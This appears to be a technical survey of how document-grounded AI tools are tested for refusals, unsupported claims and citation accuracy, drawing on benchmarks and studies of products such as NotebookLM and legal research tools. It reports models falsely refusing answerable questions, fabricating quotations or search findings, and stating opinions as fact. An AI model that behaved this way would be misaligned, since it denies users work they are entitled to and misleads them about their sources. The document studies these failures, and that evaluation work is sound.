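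Partial answers show most clearly why a whole response shouldn't be scored as simply an answer or a refusal. Suppose a tool is asked about the liability caps in twelve supplier contracts. It lists nine caps and names the three contracts in which it found none. Counting this response as a refusal ignores the nine useful findings, while counting it as an answer ignores the warning about the other three contracts. Scoring each supplier separately is fairer. If the nine caps are right and all twelve contracts contain one, the tool has answered nine parts correctly and falsely refused three. If it then names the lowest of the nine as the lowest overall, that conclusion is an unsupported statement.

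### Refusing for the right reason

Some tests also require a model to explain correctly why it can't answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could already answer and spoiled either the question or its context, using 176 methods in six categories. Uploaded contracts could have the same defects.

| Defect | Example with the contracts |
| --- | --- |
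| Ambiguity | The user asks about "the cleaning contract", but there are two |
| Contradiction | One contract gives two different liability caps |
| Missing information | No clause gives the notice period |
| False premise | The user asks why a supplier ended a contract that is still in force |
| Wrong level of detail | The user asks for the average invoice, but the files contain only two of fifty |
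| Opinion or prediction | The user asks which supplier is the most pleasant to work with |

Each defect had three levels of severity. A model should still answer a question with a mild defect but refuse one with a moderate or severe defect. Four language models wrote the defective versions, and the researchers kept a version only if all four approved it. An expert then approved 93.1% of a sample of the single-document cases and 88.3% of a sample of the multi-document cases. The final sets had 1,600 cases with one document and 1,506 with ten passages each.

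The researchers tested over 30 models, which could either answer or reply with a code for one of the defects. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%, but reached only 36.1% on several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the best accuracy on several documents, at 47.4%.

These figures count a refusal only if the model chose the right code, so they are not the rates at which the models refused. On single documents, for example, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but gave the right reason for just 54.1% of them.

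When a refusal gives the right reason, the user knows what to do next. If the uploaded documents contain two conflicting liability caps, a reply that the cap is missing would lead the user to look for another file instead of asking which cap applies.

However, the categories overlap. For the spending question, a model could reply either that the total is missing or that a price list has the wrong level of detail. Muhamed and colleagues settle such cases by a fixed order of priority, with the wrong level of detail first. A model that chose "missing" would get no credit, although both replies would serve the user equally well. The models often used "missing" as a catch-all. On single documents, even the best model identified only 31.1% of the cases with the wrong level of detail. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the classification rather than from unsafe answers.

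The results also show a trade-off between false and missed refusals. On single documents, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. o4-mini refused only 17.8% of them, but it answered 21.5% of the questions it should have refused, about five times as many as GPT-4o. Across the models, lower missed refusal rates tended to go with higher false refusal rates (a correlation of −0.78). The test measured false refusals on mildly spoiled questions, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary ones.

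### Gaps and conflicts in company documents

Miao and colleagues tested 13 models under conditions closer to office work. Their questions covered fields such as law, finance and medicine, and each came with about eight requirements on average, for things such as format, tone and citations.

When the documents were on the right subject but lacked the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 refused most often, at 42.7%, so its missed refusal rate was 57.3%. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 refused only 6.6% of the time. These results resemble those of Chen and colleagues, described earlier.

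The study does not report a matching false refusal rate, because it scored refusals only on the 227 cases with gaps. A model that refused everything would have ranked first with 100%. The other requirements in each prompt may also have made refusing harder, since a request for a table with five rows encourages a model to fill all five.

In another 309 cases, the documents contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 recognized the most conflicts, at 44.3%, and GPT-4.1 the fewest, at 18.5%. The researchers had created 282 of these conflicts, and the other 27 were natural. On average, the models recognized 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the artificial ones. That difference is not statistically significant, though 27 cases are too few to rule out a real one.

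### Whether instructions help

In some of these cases, the prompt told the model how to handle missing or conflicting evidence. With these instructions, all 13 models recognized significantly more conflicts, but only two refused significantly more often when the answer was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often, though this change could be due to chance.

A model can find a contradiction once told to look, because it is visible in the text, but to detect a gap the model has to establish that none of the passages contains the answer. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers used different questions with and without instructions instead of assigning the instructions at random.

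Other tests found larger benefits. Adding one instruction almost eliminated unsupported claims in Mohammadi's small test. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when not to answer increased refusals without making many more of them wrong. On the *Minecraft* questions, however, the prompt that Muhamed and colleagues had used to restrict models to the supplied text caused many false refusals. Developers should therefore measure both error rates before and after adding an instruction.

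Another option is to change what the search returns. Chandradevan and colleagues compared an instruction in the prompt with a message from the search tool that it had found no reliable results. In one version, the message also suggested trying a different search or answering "unknown". The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused, averaged over two sets of questions.

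| Model | Normal search results | Instruction in the prompt | "Nothing found" message | Message with suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |

The message worked far better than the instruction for the three smaller models, but only when it replaced the passages. When the tool returned the usual passages with a warning that they might be unreliable, these models refused 29% of the questions on average, compared with 24% without the warning.

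The message hardly changed how Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in this October 2026 test, replied, and they often answered from memory. Memory helped with some of these public facts, but close to half of their replies were still wrong or hedged. The instruction worked better for them, but it led Opus 5.5 to withhold more right answers than wrong or hedged ones. Its correct answers from memory fell from 41% to 26%, while its wrong or hedged answers fell only from 51% to 47%.

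If the documents were private contracts, the models would have no such answers to lose. The test does not show whether they would refuse or give a plausible figure such as 30 days.

Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search for exact answers, did worse, refusing to answer less than 1% of the questions after the "nothing found" message. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave instead, its reasoning described a finding that the search had not returned.

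The figures in the table assume a search tool that always detects when the answer is missing, without false alarms. Real detectors are much less accurate. One detector, set to raise false alarms on at most 5% of answerable questions, recognized only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model used as a stricter judge recognized 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. For models that follow the message, a detector like that mostly replaces missed refusals with false ones.

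Training a model to refuse involves a similar trade-off. On the *Minecraft* questions, a model with 3 billion parameters refused 35.7% of the unanswerable questions before this training and 89.3% after it, but it then also refused more than half of the answerable ones.

### More searching and longer reasoning

A second search can find a clause that the first one missed, but it also gives the model more related text to guess from. In the *Minecraft* test, models refused 17.1% of the unanswerable questions on average without retrieval and 56.4% with a single search. When they could request up to two more searches, they refused 46.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, rising from 68.5% to 69.3%.

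In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly refused a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search. After further searches, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The same mistake with contracts would be to give the security contract's notice period when asked about the cleaning contract. Thakur and colleagues could not determine whether the extra text or the prompt that offered more searches caused the drop in refusals. Giving models ten passages instead of five also reduced refusals, which suggests that the extra text was at least partly responsible.

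Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *HopRefusalBench*, using 889 multi-step questions that contain a flaw, such as a false premise. Nine of the ten models declined a smaller share of the questions for the right reason when they had access to a search tool. GPT-5.4's share fell from 28.5% to 25.2%. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, reached only 42.9% with search.

In this test, a model could also succeed by asking for clarification or correcting the premise. When the models declined to answer, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time, so most failures came from answering or from running out of searches. Muhamed and colleagues found that models gave the right reason much less often, perhaps because they had to choose a single code instead of explaining the problem in their own words. Xie and colleagues did not instruct the models to refuse and turned off extended reasoning,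 so the scores reflect default behavior.

Longer reasoning does not reliably improve refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models with versions trained to reason and found that the reasoning versions refused 24% less often on average. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. In the test by Muhamed and colleagues, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. By contrast, Miao and colleagues found that the reasoning version of a large Qwen3 model refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard one when documents lacked the answer.

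The *Minecraft* test suggests one reason for the disagreement. Without retrieval, turning on reasoning significantly lowered refusals for eight of 13 models and raised them for none. When models stopped refusing, they most often claimed that the item did not exist. With retrieved passages, the effect varied from model to model. Reasoning probably helps most when a model uses it to check the text, and does harm when the model uses it to build an answer from memory.

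Among the 27 models in the *Minecraft* test, larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models refused significantly more of the unanswerable questions.

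## Measuring unsupported statements

A tool that answers instead of refusing can still mix statements that the files support with others that they don't. Researchers usually measure this by splitting the answer into claims, finding the text that each claim should rest on and judging whether the text supports it. They then calculate:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Choices made along the way can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

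### From an answer to a list of claims

Suppose the user asks what the company has agreed with the packaging supplier about payment and prices. The tool replies: "The company must pay invoices within 30 days, and late payments carry interest at 4% a year. It can withhold disputed sums. The supplier must send invoices by email. Its prices are fixed for the first year and are the lowest in the region."

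These four sentences contain six claims. The program that splits the answer has to replace "it" with "the company" in the third claim so that the claim can be checked on its own. The program also has to keep every number and condition, because "late payments carry interest" is easier to support than "late payments carry interest at 4% a year".

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses a language model to split an answer into claims. The model splits one sentence at a time and keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It receives only the answer, so the source text can't influence how it words the claims. When the model split the whole answer at once, the checker missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. On question-answering tasks, it flagged 83.0% of the answers with errors, compared with 89.2% when the model split one sentence at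 a time.

### Which text to check against

Suppose the search selected the contract's introduction and its clauses on payment, late payment, disputed sums and invoices, but missed the letter and a clause on price changes. The introduction records that the supplier believes its prices are the lowest in the region.

| Claim | Selected passages | Whole packaging contract | All the files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
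| Invoices are due in 30 days | Supported | Supported | Contradicted by the letter |
| Late payments carry 4% interest | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The company can withhold disputed sums | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The supplier must email its invoices | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Prices are fixed for the first year | Not found | Supported | Supported |
| The prices are the lowest in the region | Only as the supplier's opinion | Only as the supplier's opinion | Only as the supplier's opinion |
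| Faithfulness | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |

The score rises when the checker reads the whole contract, because the contract confirms the model's guess about fixed prices. It falls back to its original value when the checker also reads the letter, which changes the payment term to 45 days. Different claims fail in the first and last checks, so a developer needs the result for each claim as well as the total.

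None of the three texts supports the claim about the lowest prices, because the contract states only that the supplier believes it. A judge can easily mark such a claim as supported, since nearly every word of it appears in the contract. Yu and colleagues list this as a known weakness of their checker, which sometimes treats a tentative statement and a firm one as equivalent.

Judges also need a rule for claims that are partly supported. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores an answer against reference texts and counts a claim as grounded only if the texts support all of it. Under that rule, the score depends on how the answer is split into claims. If a program treated the last sentence as a single claim about prices, the selected passages would support four of the answer's five claims, and its faithfulness would rise from 67% to 80%.

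### What faithfulness leaves out

If the tool had left out both claims about prices, its answer would have scored 100% against the selected passages and still given the wrong payment term. The sentence "The company must pay the supplier's invoices" alone would score 100% against any of the three texts but be useless as an answer. Faithfulness penalizes unsupported claims but not missing ones, so a tool can raise its score by making fewer claims.

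Miao and colleagues therefore paired faithfulness with a measure of completeness. They divided the relevant claims in the passages into core and supplementary ones, then calculated:

completeness = 0.7 × share of core claims included + 0.3 × share of supplementary claims included

Suppose the passages for the liability question contain all twelve caps, which are the core claims, and some supplementary details about exceptions. An answer with nine correct caps and no exceptions would be 100% faithful but only 52.5% complete (0.7 × 9 ÷ 12). If the search had found only nine of the caps, the same answer would score 70% for completeness, because the measure covers only claims in the retrieved passages and leaves out any the search missed.

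On 447 cases in which some of the passages were irrelevant, the 13 models' average scores ranged from 63.9% to 76.8% for faithfulness and from 56.4% to 68.5% for completeness. The two measures ranked the models differently. GLM-4.5 had the second-highest faithfulness, at 76.6%, but its answers were less complete than those of the least faithful model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

Some tests score whole answers instead of claims and fail an answer if any claim is unsupported. Long answers are much more likely to fail these tests. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with six claims has a 74% chance of passing and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. A tool that writes 20-claim answers could therefore have a faithfulness of 95% and a pass rate of 36%.

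### Citations that exist and citations that support

A program can easily confirm that a cited file and quotation exist, but whether they support the claim is a separate question. The usual measures come from ALCE, a 2023 test of answers with citations by Tianyu Gao and colleagues:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their own citations ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

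In ALCE, a citation fails the precision test if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement just as well without it. If a statement's citations together don't fully support it, they all fail.

Suppose the tool had attached these citations to its answer about the packaging supplier.

| Claim | Citations | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices are due in 30 days | Payment clause | Full |
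| Late payments carry 4% interest | Late-payment clause, introduction | Full, but the introduction adds nothing |
| The company can withhold disputed sums | Disputed-sums clause | Full |
| The supplier must email its invoices | None | None |
| Prices are fixed for the first year | None | None |
| The prices are the lowest in the region | Introduction | Not enough |

Citations fully support three of the six claims, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations contribute support, so precision is 60%. Recall is lower than faithfulness (67%) because the tool didn't cite the clause about emailing invoices, although that clause was among the selected passages.

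When recall is low, users have to search the files to check a claim, and when precision is low, they open citations that don't help. The citation for the lowest prices is the most misleading of the five because it leads to a real sentence about the supplier's prices, which someone reading quickly could take as confirmation.

Neither measure detects an outdated source. The citation for the 30-day term exists and fully supports the claim, so it gets full marks on both measures, even though the letter has changed the term.

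Google Cloud's service takes a finished answer and returns citations for its claims. These citations show where a claim has support, but they don't show that the model used that text when it wrote the answer.

### People as judges

Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard for testing other judges, but people miss many unsupported statements. RAGTruth, a collection of model answers published in 2024, became a popular test for programs that detect hallucinations. Its annotators marked the stretches of each answer that they found unsupported by the source text. For a later version, RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers again, and the number of marked stretches in them rose from 86 to 865.

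Yu and colleagues then relabeled the full test set of 2,675 answers. They had a language model look for labels that seemed wrong, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases it flagged. They found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as clean.

Many of the missed errors were small, though similar errors in a contract could change what each party owes. One source reported that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer listed 100 passengers and five crew. Another answer changed the name Joe Doe to the more familiar John Doe. Of the 3,540 newly marked stretches of text, 39% were generalizations that went beyond the source and 18% were inferences stated as fact.

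Agreement between annotators is therefore no guarantee that they found everything, since both can miss the same detail. Simple percentages of agreement have another problem. If 80% of answers are faithful, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 80% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

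On 150 samples in the test by Miao and colleagues, experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The language model used as a judge agreed with the experts' labels 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.77. These figures cover several kinds of judgment, some of which were probably easier than checking whether a statement was supported. The model's kappa was 0.93 for recognizing whether a reply had pointed out a conflict.

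### Entailment models and language models

Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG, offers a detector called HHEM that works much like an entailment model. It compares a whole answer with its source and scores the answer from 0 to 1. Vectara treats a score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

When Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's detector on RAGTruth++, every answer it flagged contained an error, but it flagged only 26.9% of the answers that had one. On the larger relabeled set, it flagged 60.8% of the answers with errors, and 89.4% of its flags were right. Yu and colleagues suggest that detectors that give the whole answer a single score often miss errors in answers that are mostly correct. The answer about the packaging supplier is one such answer, since the passages support four of its six claims.

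Large language models can follow more detailed instructions, but their judgments are also unreliable. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared several models with people at judging whether the source supported every claim in each of 320 responses. The published rates imply that people approved 252 responses and rejected 68. The table shows how the models performed with the prompts used in the two versions of FACTS Grounding, a test of answers based on a supplied document.

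| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly rejected | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 1 | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o, version 1 | 20 of 68 | 29 of 252 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 1 | 19 of 68 | 54 of 252 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, version 2 | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, version 2 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |

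Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often but approved almost everything, including 58 of the 68 responses that people had rejected. GPT-5 caught the most errors but also rejected more than a quarter of the good responses. The kappa for each of the version 2 judges works out to only about 0.3. Errors in the human labels may explain some of the disagreement, given how much the RAGTruth annotators missed.

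Language models also tend to favor their own writing. Cheng and colleagues use two judge models from different companies to reduce this bias, but averaging the judges' scores can't remove it if each judge favors models from its own company.

### Checking claim by claim

RT4CHART, the checker that Yu and colleagues built, splits an answer into claims and judges each one separately to try to catch small errors. It divides the source into chunks of 25 sentences, with each new chunk repeating the last ten sentences of the previous one. A language model compares every claim with every chunk and labels the claim supported, contradicted or absent. If any chunk contradicts a claim, the claim provisionally counts as contradicted. Otherwise, it counts as supported if at least one chunk supports it.

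The model then checks each claim again with the full source, using the first result only as a hint about where to look. In the paper's example, an answer includes the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the source limits the offer to verified new users, and another, two sentences later, gives the length of the extension. With two-sentence chunks, no chunk supports the whole claim, so the model can confirm the claim only in the second check. RT4CHART flags the answer if any claim is still contradicted by the source or absent from it.

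The table compares RT4CHART with two other detectors. LettuceDetect is a small model trained to mark unsupported words. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, and recall is the share of answers with an error that the detector flags.

| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision | RAGTruth++: recall | Relabeled set: precision | Relabeled set: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
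| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |

RT4CHART finds far more of the errors, and its extra false alarms seem acceptable when a person will review the flagged answers. Yu and colleagues report that its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 83% higher than the best rival's on RAGTruth++ (0.776 compared with 0.424 for Vectara). Much of that gain comes from using a language model at all, since a single prompt that gave the same model, GPT-4o mini, the whole source and answer reached 0.727.

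Splitting the answer helped much more with locating errors. The F1 for marking the right words was 0.404 for RT4CHART and 0.081 for the single prompt. Even so, only about half of the text that RT4CHART marked in RAGTruth++ was wrong.

The results on the relabeled set call for some caution because the researchers who built the checker also produced the labels, and a language model chose which old labels they reviewed. An error that both the model and the original annotators missed would still count as correct text, which could favor detectors that work like that model. On RAGTruth++, the more independent test, RT4CHART missed 28% of the answers with errors. With a stronger model, GLM-4.7, it missed less than 2%, and 81% of its flags were correct.

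Checking an answer cost about one cent with GPT-4o mini, but the sources were short compared with a folder of contracts. If an average sentence has 20 words, the twelve contracts contain about 18,000 sentences, or 1,200 chunks. Comparing six claims against every chunk would take about 7,200 comparisons before the second check began. It would be cheaper to run a new search for each claim and give the judge the results. A search for changes to the packaging supplier's payment terms might also find the letter that the original search missed.

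If the letter were added and the tool correctly answered "45 days", the first check would mark that answer as contradicted by the old clause, and the second would have to detect that the letter overrides the clause. Yu and colleagues note that RT4CHART tends to flag good answers when the source contradicts itself. RT4CHART could therefore reject the right answer when it has both documents, even though it could approve the wrong one when it has only the contract.

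### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding gives a model a document, or a set of reviews, and a request that it can fulfill from the text. The model must use only that text. Typical requests are to answer a question, summarize the document or rewrite it. The texts cover fields such as law, finance and medicine, but the test excludes requests that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

A response passes only if the text supports every claim that needs support. The judges also reject responses that avoid the question, which prevents a model from scoring well just by saying little. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and the model replies that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this statement, but the response fails because it gives no reasons.

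Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test with 1,719 examples, and the top score was 83.6%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a later score of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as reported by the model's developer. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published a score of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the second version of the test, which kept the same prompts but changed the judges. The two Gemini scores may not come from exactly the same model, but stricter judges probably account for most of the drop, since the old ones passed most unsupported responses.

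| Model | FACTS Grounding, December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The top four models come from the two companies whose models act as judges, and two of the four are the judges themselves. Favoritism by the judges can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 and o3 also come from OpenAI and did much worse. Newer models were not always better: Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both scored below their predecessors.

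In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That may be close to the highest score the test allows. If the judges wrongly rejected good responses as often as they did in the comparison with people, a model that fully supported every claim would score only about 78%. This ceiling is rough, since the judges' error rates probably vary from model to model, but it means that small gaps near the top are weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

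### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has models summarize one article at a time and ranks them by how often their summaries contain a hallucination, as judged by its own HHEM detector. The version of the ranking launched in late 2025 uses over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them. Each summary must be at most a fifth of the article's length and use only information from the article, without drawing inferences.

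Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. By this detector's standard, a model with stronger reasoning does not necessarily write more faithful summaries.

These rates depend heavily on HHEM, which missed 39% to 73% of the faulty answers in the tests by Yu and colleagues. If one model makes obvious errors and another makes subtle ones, the detector could rank them in the wrong order. Vectara also has a commercial interest, since it sells both the detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations.

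The leaderboard leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. Vectara's chart of the top 25 models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles, but refusals within that limit can still lower a model's rate. Suppose a model would make errors in ten of 100 summaries and refuses to write five of those ten. It still meets the 95% requirement, and its rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 ÷ 95).

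### What these tests miss about many documents

Both tests limit their texts to about 32,000 tokens, so neither could include any of the 40,000-token contracts. They supply the text directly, so they don't test whether a tool can find the right passages. Neither is designed to test whether a model recognizes that one document amends another, although the sets of reviews in FACTS Grounding require the model to combine sources to some extent.

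A model that received only the old payment clause and answered "30 days" would pass both tests. The results can still help a company choose the model that writes the answers, since a model that distorts one short document will probably distort passages from twelve contracts too. But the scores predate the models released in late 2026, so a company choosing one now would do better to test it on its own files, including some questions whose answers depend on an amendment.

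## Tests of finished tools and how to trace an error to its cause

Tests of finished tools come closest to what a user experiences, but a wrong answer could come from the file reader, the search, the model or the developer's instructions.

### Three tools and 300 documents

Hagar and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, the kind of collection a reporter might assemble. They asked five questions, which ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with page numbers for the testimony.

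The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents. They chose the smaller samples at random but always included the two documents named in the specific questions. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 files per project, so it gave ten answers and the other tools gave 15 each. One researcher checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12.

| Tool | How it used the documents | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
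| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | Retrieval | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Everything in the context | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Retrieval, with citations | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but both rates are 40% either way. The counts above match the paper's description of its method and add up to 36 hallucinations, which fits its statement that the five worst made up 14% of the total.

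Half of the hallucinations were moderate, meaning false but plausible. The five worst were fundamentally distorted or made up. In one, ChatGPT presented the ban as a response by American lawmakers to Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned.

Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations, which took two main forms. The tools described a document's purpose or audience with no basis in the text, for example by calling a filing "intended for legal practitioners". They also presented opinions as facts, such as a view of TikTok's dangers that a senator gave at a hearing. The claim that the packaging supplier's prices are the lowest in the region is the same kind of error. Outright invention was less common, though several hallucinations included made-up quotations.

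Gemini had all the documents in its context (about 923,000 tokens at most), so a failed search can't explain its errors. At least some of these misreadings would therefore remain even if a tool's search were perfect.

NotebookLM did best, but the test was too small to show by how much. With 15 answers, its true hallucination rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If NotebookLM and Gemini were equally reliable, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five. One person labeled the answers, and nobody checked the labels. The tools also used different models and selected text differently, so the test can't show whether NotebookLM's citations caused its lower rate, as the researchers suggest.

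The study did not count omissions. It also dates from July and August 2025, and all three products have changed since then.

### Newer tests on uploaded files

In a December 2024 test reported in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, NotebookLM answered 74% of 121 medical exam questions correctly with course notes and 67% without them. It must therefore have answered many questions from something other than the notes. This gives reason to doubt the common belief, expressed in Boston College's guide for university staff and students, *Gemini Gems vs. NotebookLM* (2026), that NotebookLM rarely hallucinates because it refuses to guess.

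NotebookLM's refusals also varied between runs. Without the notes, it left two questions unanswered in the first run, 19 in the second and 17 in the third. A single refusal or answer is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will behave next time.

The most recent test, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (November 2026), had Claude, NotebookLM and OpenAI's coding agent Codex build a database of how 102 articles used the weather term "Spanish plume". For each article, the tools had to supply a quotation and judge whether the article discussed the term substantially or only mentioned it in passing.

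| | Codex | Claude | NotebookLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotations supplied | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Quotations that matched the article word for word | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Passing mentions wrongly judged substantial | 79% | 40% | 77% |

All three tools covered every article, and most of their quotations were exact. NotebookLM's seven inexact quotations came from the right articles but dropped or changed words without marking the change. Such changes might do little harm in a literature review, but the meaning of a contract can depend on a word such as "unless".

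The tools were much worse at judging what the quotations showed. Agreement with the benchmark, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.34 for Claude and 0.09, little better than chance, for the other two. So a tool can quote a source perfectly and still misjudge it, much as the tools in the TikTok test did.

*Who Speaks Matters* (2026) tested a task closer to the liability question. It compared NotebookLM with a research system on 15 topics from Italian parliamentary debates, where a complete answer had to cover every political group. The research system writes a separate part of the answer for each group, so it can't leave one out. The paper reports that NotebookLM omitted one or more groups 5% of the time, but this probably means that it missed 5% of the groups on average, because one incomplete answer out of 15 would already be 7%. At that rate, a tool would find all twelve liability caps only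 54% of the time, again assuming that each miss is independent of the others. Human judges still gave NotebookLM the higher score for answer quality, so a well-written answer can be incomplete.

Google also compared the 2026 upgrade of NotebookLM with the old version, and *Gemini 3.5 and Antigravity come to Google NotebookLM* reports that the upgrade won in all five of Google's categories. One category combines correctness, relevance and support from the user's sources, according to Google's *Do better research with NotebookLM*. A win there suggests an improvement but doesn't show how often either version makes an unsupported statement.

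### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* is larger and more careful than any of these tests, but it tested tools that search legal databases instead of uploaded files. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions afterward that made the tools look bad. Legal experts graded every answer by hand, and a second grader agreed with the first on 85% of a sample.

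| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Incomplete answers include refusals and correct answers without citations. Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it gave so few complete answers. Of its complete answers, 46% contained a hallucination, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated on 43% of all questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

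The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. An answer could have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
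| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw needed a model that interpreted passages more accurately. In one case, Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognizing the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker. Hagar and colleagues found the same loss of attribution.

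Lexis+ AI made an error that is even closer to the payment question. It described a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned the rule. So finding the document that changes a rule is not always enough. A tool could retrieve and cite the packaging letter and still answer "30 days".

Westlaw sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep bad sources out of the citations also made it harder to check the statements that relied on those sources.

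These results date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterward. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested newer models, though in research systems rather than commercial products. On one set of questions about legal rules, Llama 3 8B with a keyword search hallucinated in 39.4% of its answers. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of all the systems with the same search, so the choice of model accounted for much of the difference. When questions in that set had a false premise, every answer from Mixtral 8x7B, another small model, contained at least one hallucinated claim. The commercial tools had handled such questions fairly well two years earlier.

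### Errors that experts overlook

All these tests depend on someone noticing the errors. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied how well scientists notice errors in answers about papers they wrote. They built a question-answering system around Mixtral 8x7B, and two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their own papers. The team sorted the errors in the answers into categories and used these to make a checklist. After further testing, the final checklist listed 20 kinds of error in seven categories.

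Ten other scientists then wrote 12 questions each about three of their own papers. They read the answers first without the checklist and then with it. Without the checklist, all ten noticed that the system had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed made-up citation details, such as a wrong author or journal. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the study's table, although its text names only five. Reading the answers a second time may also have helped.

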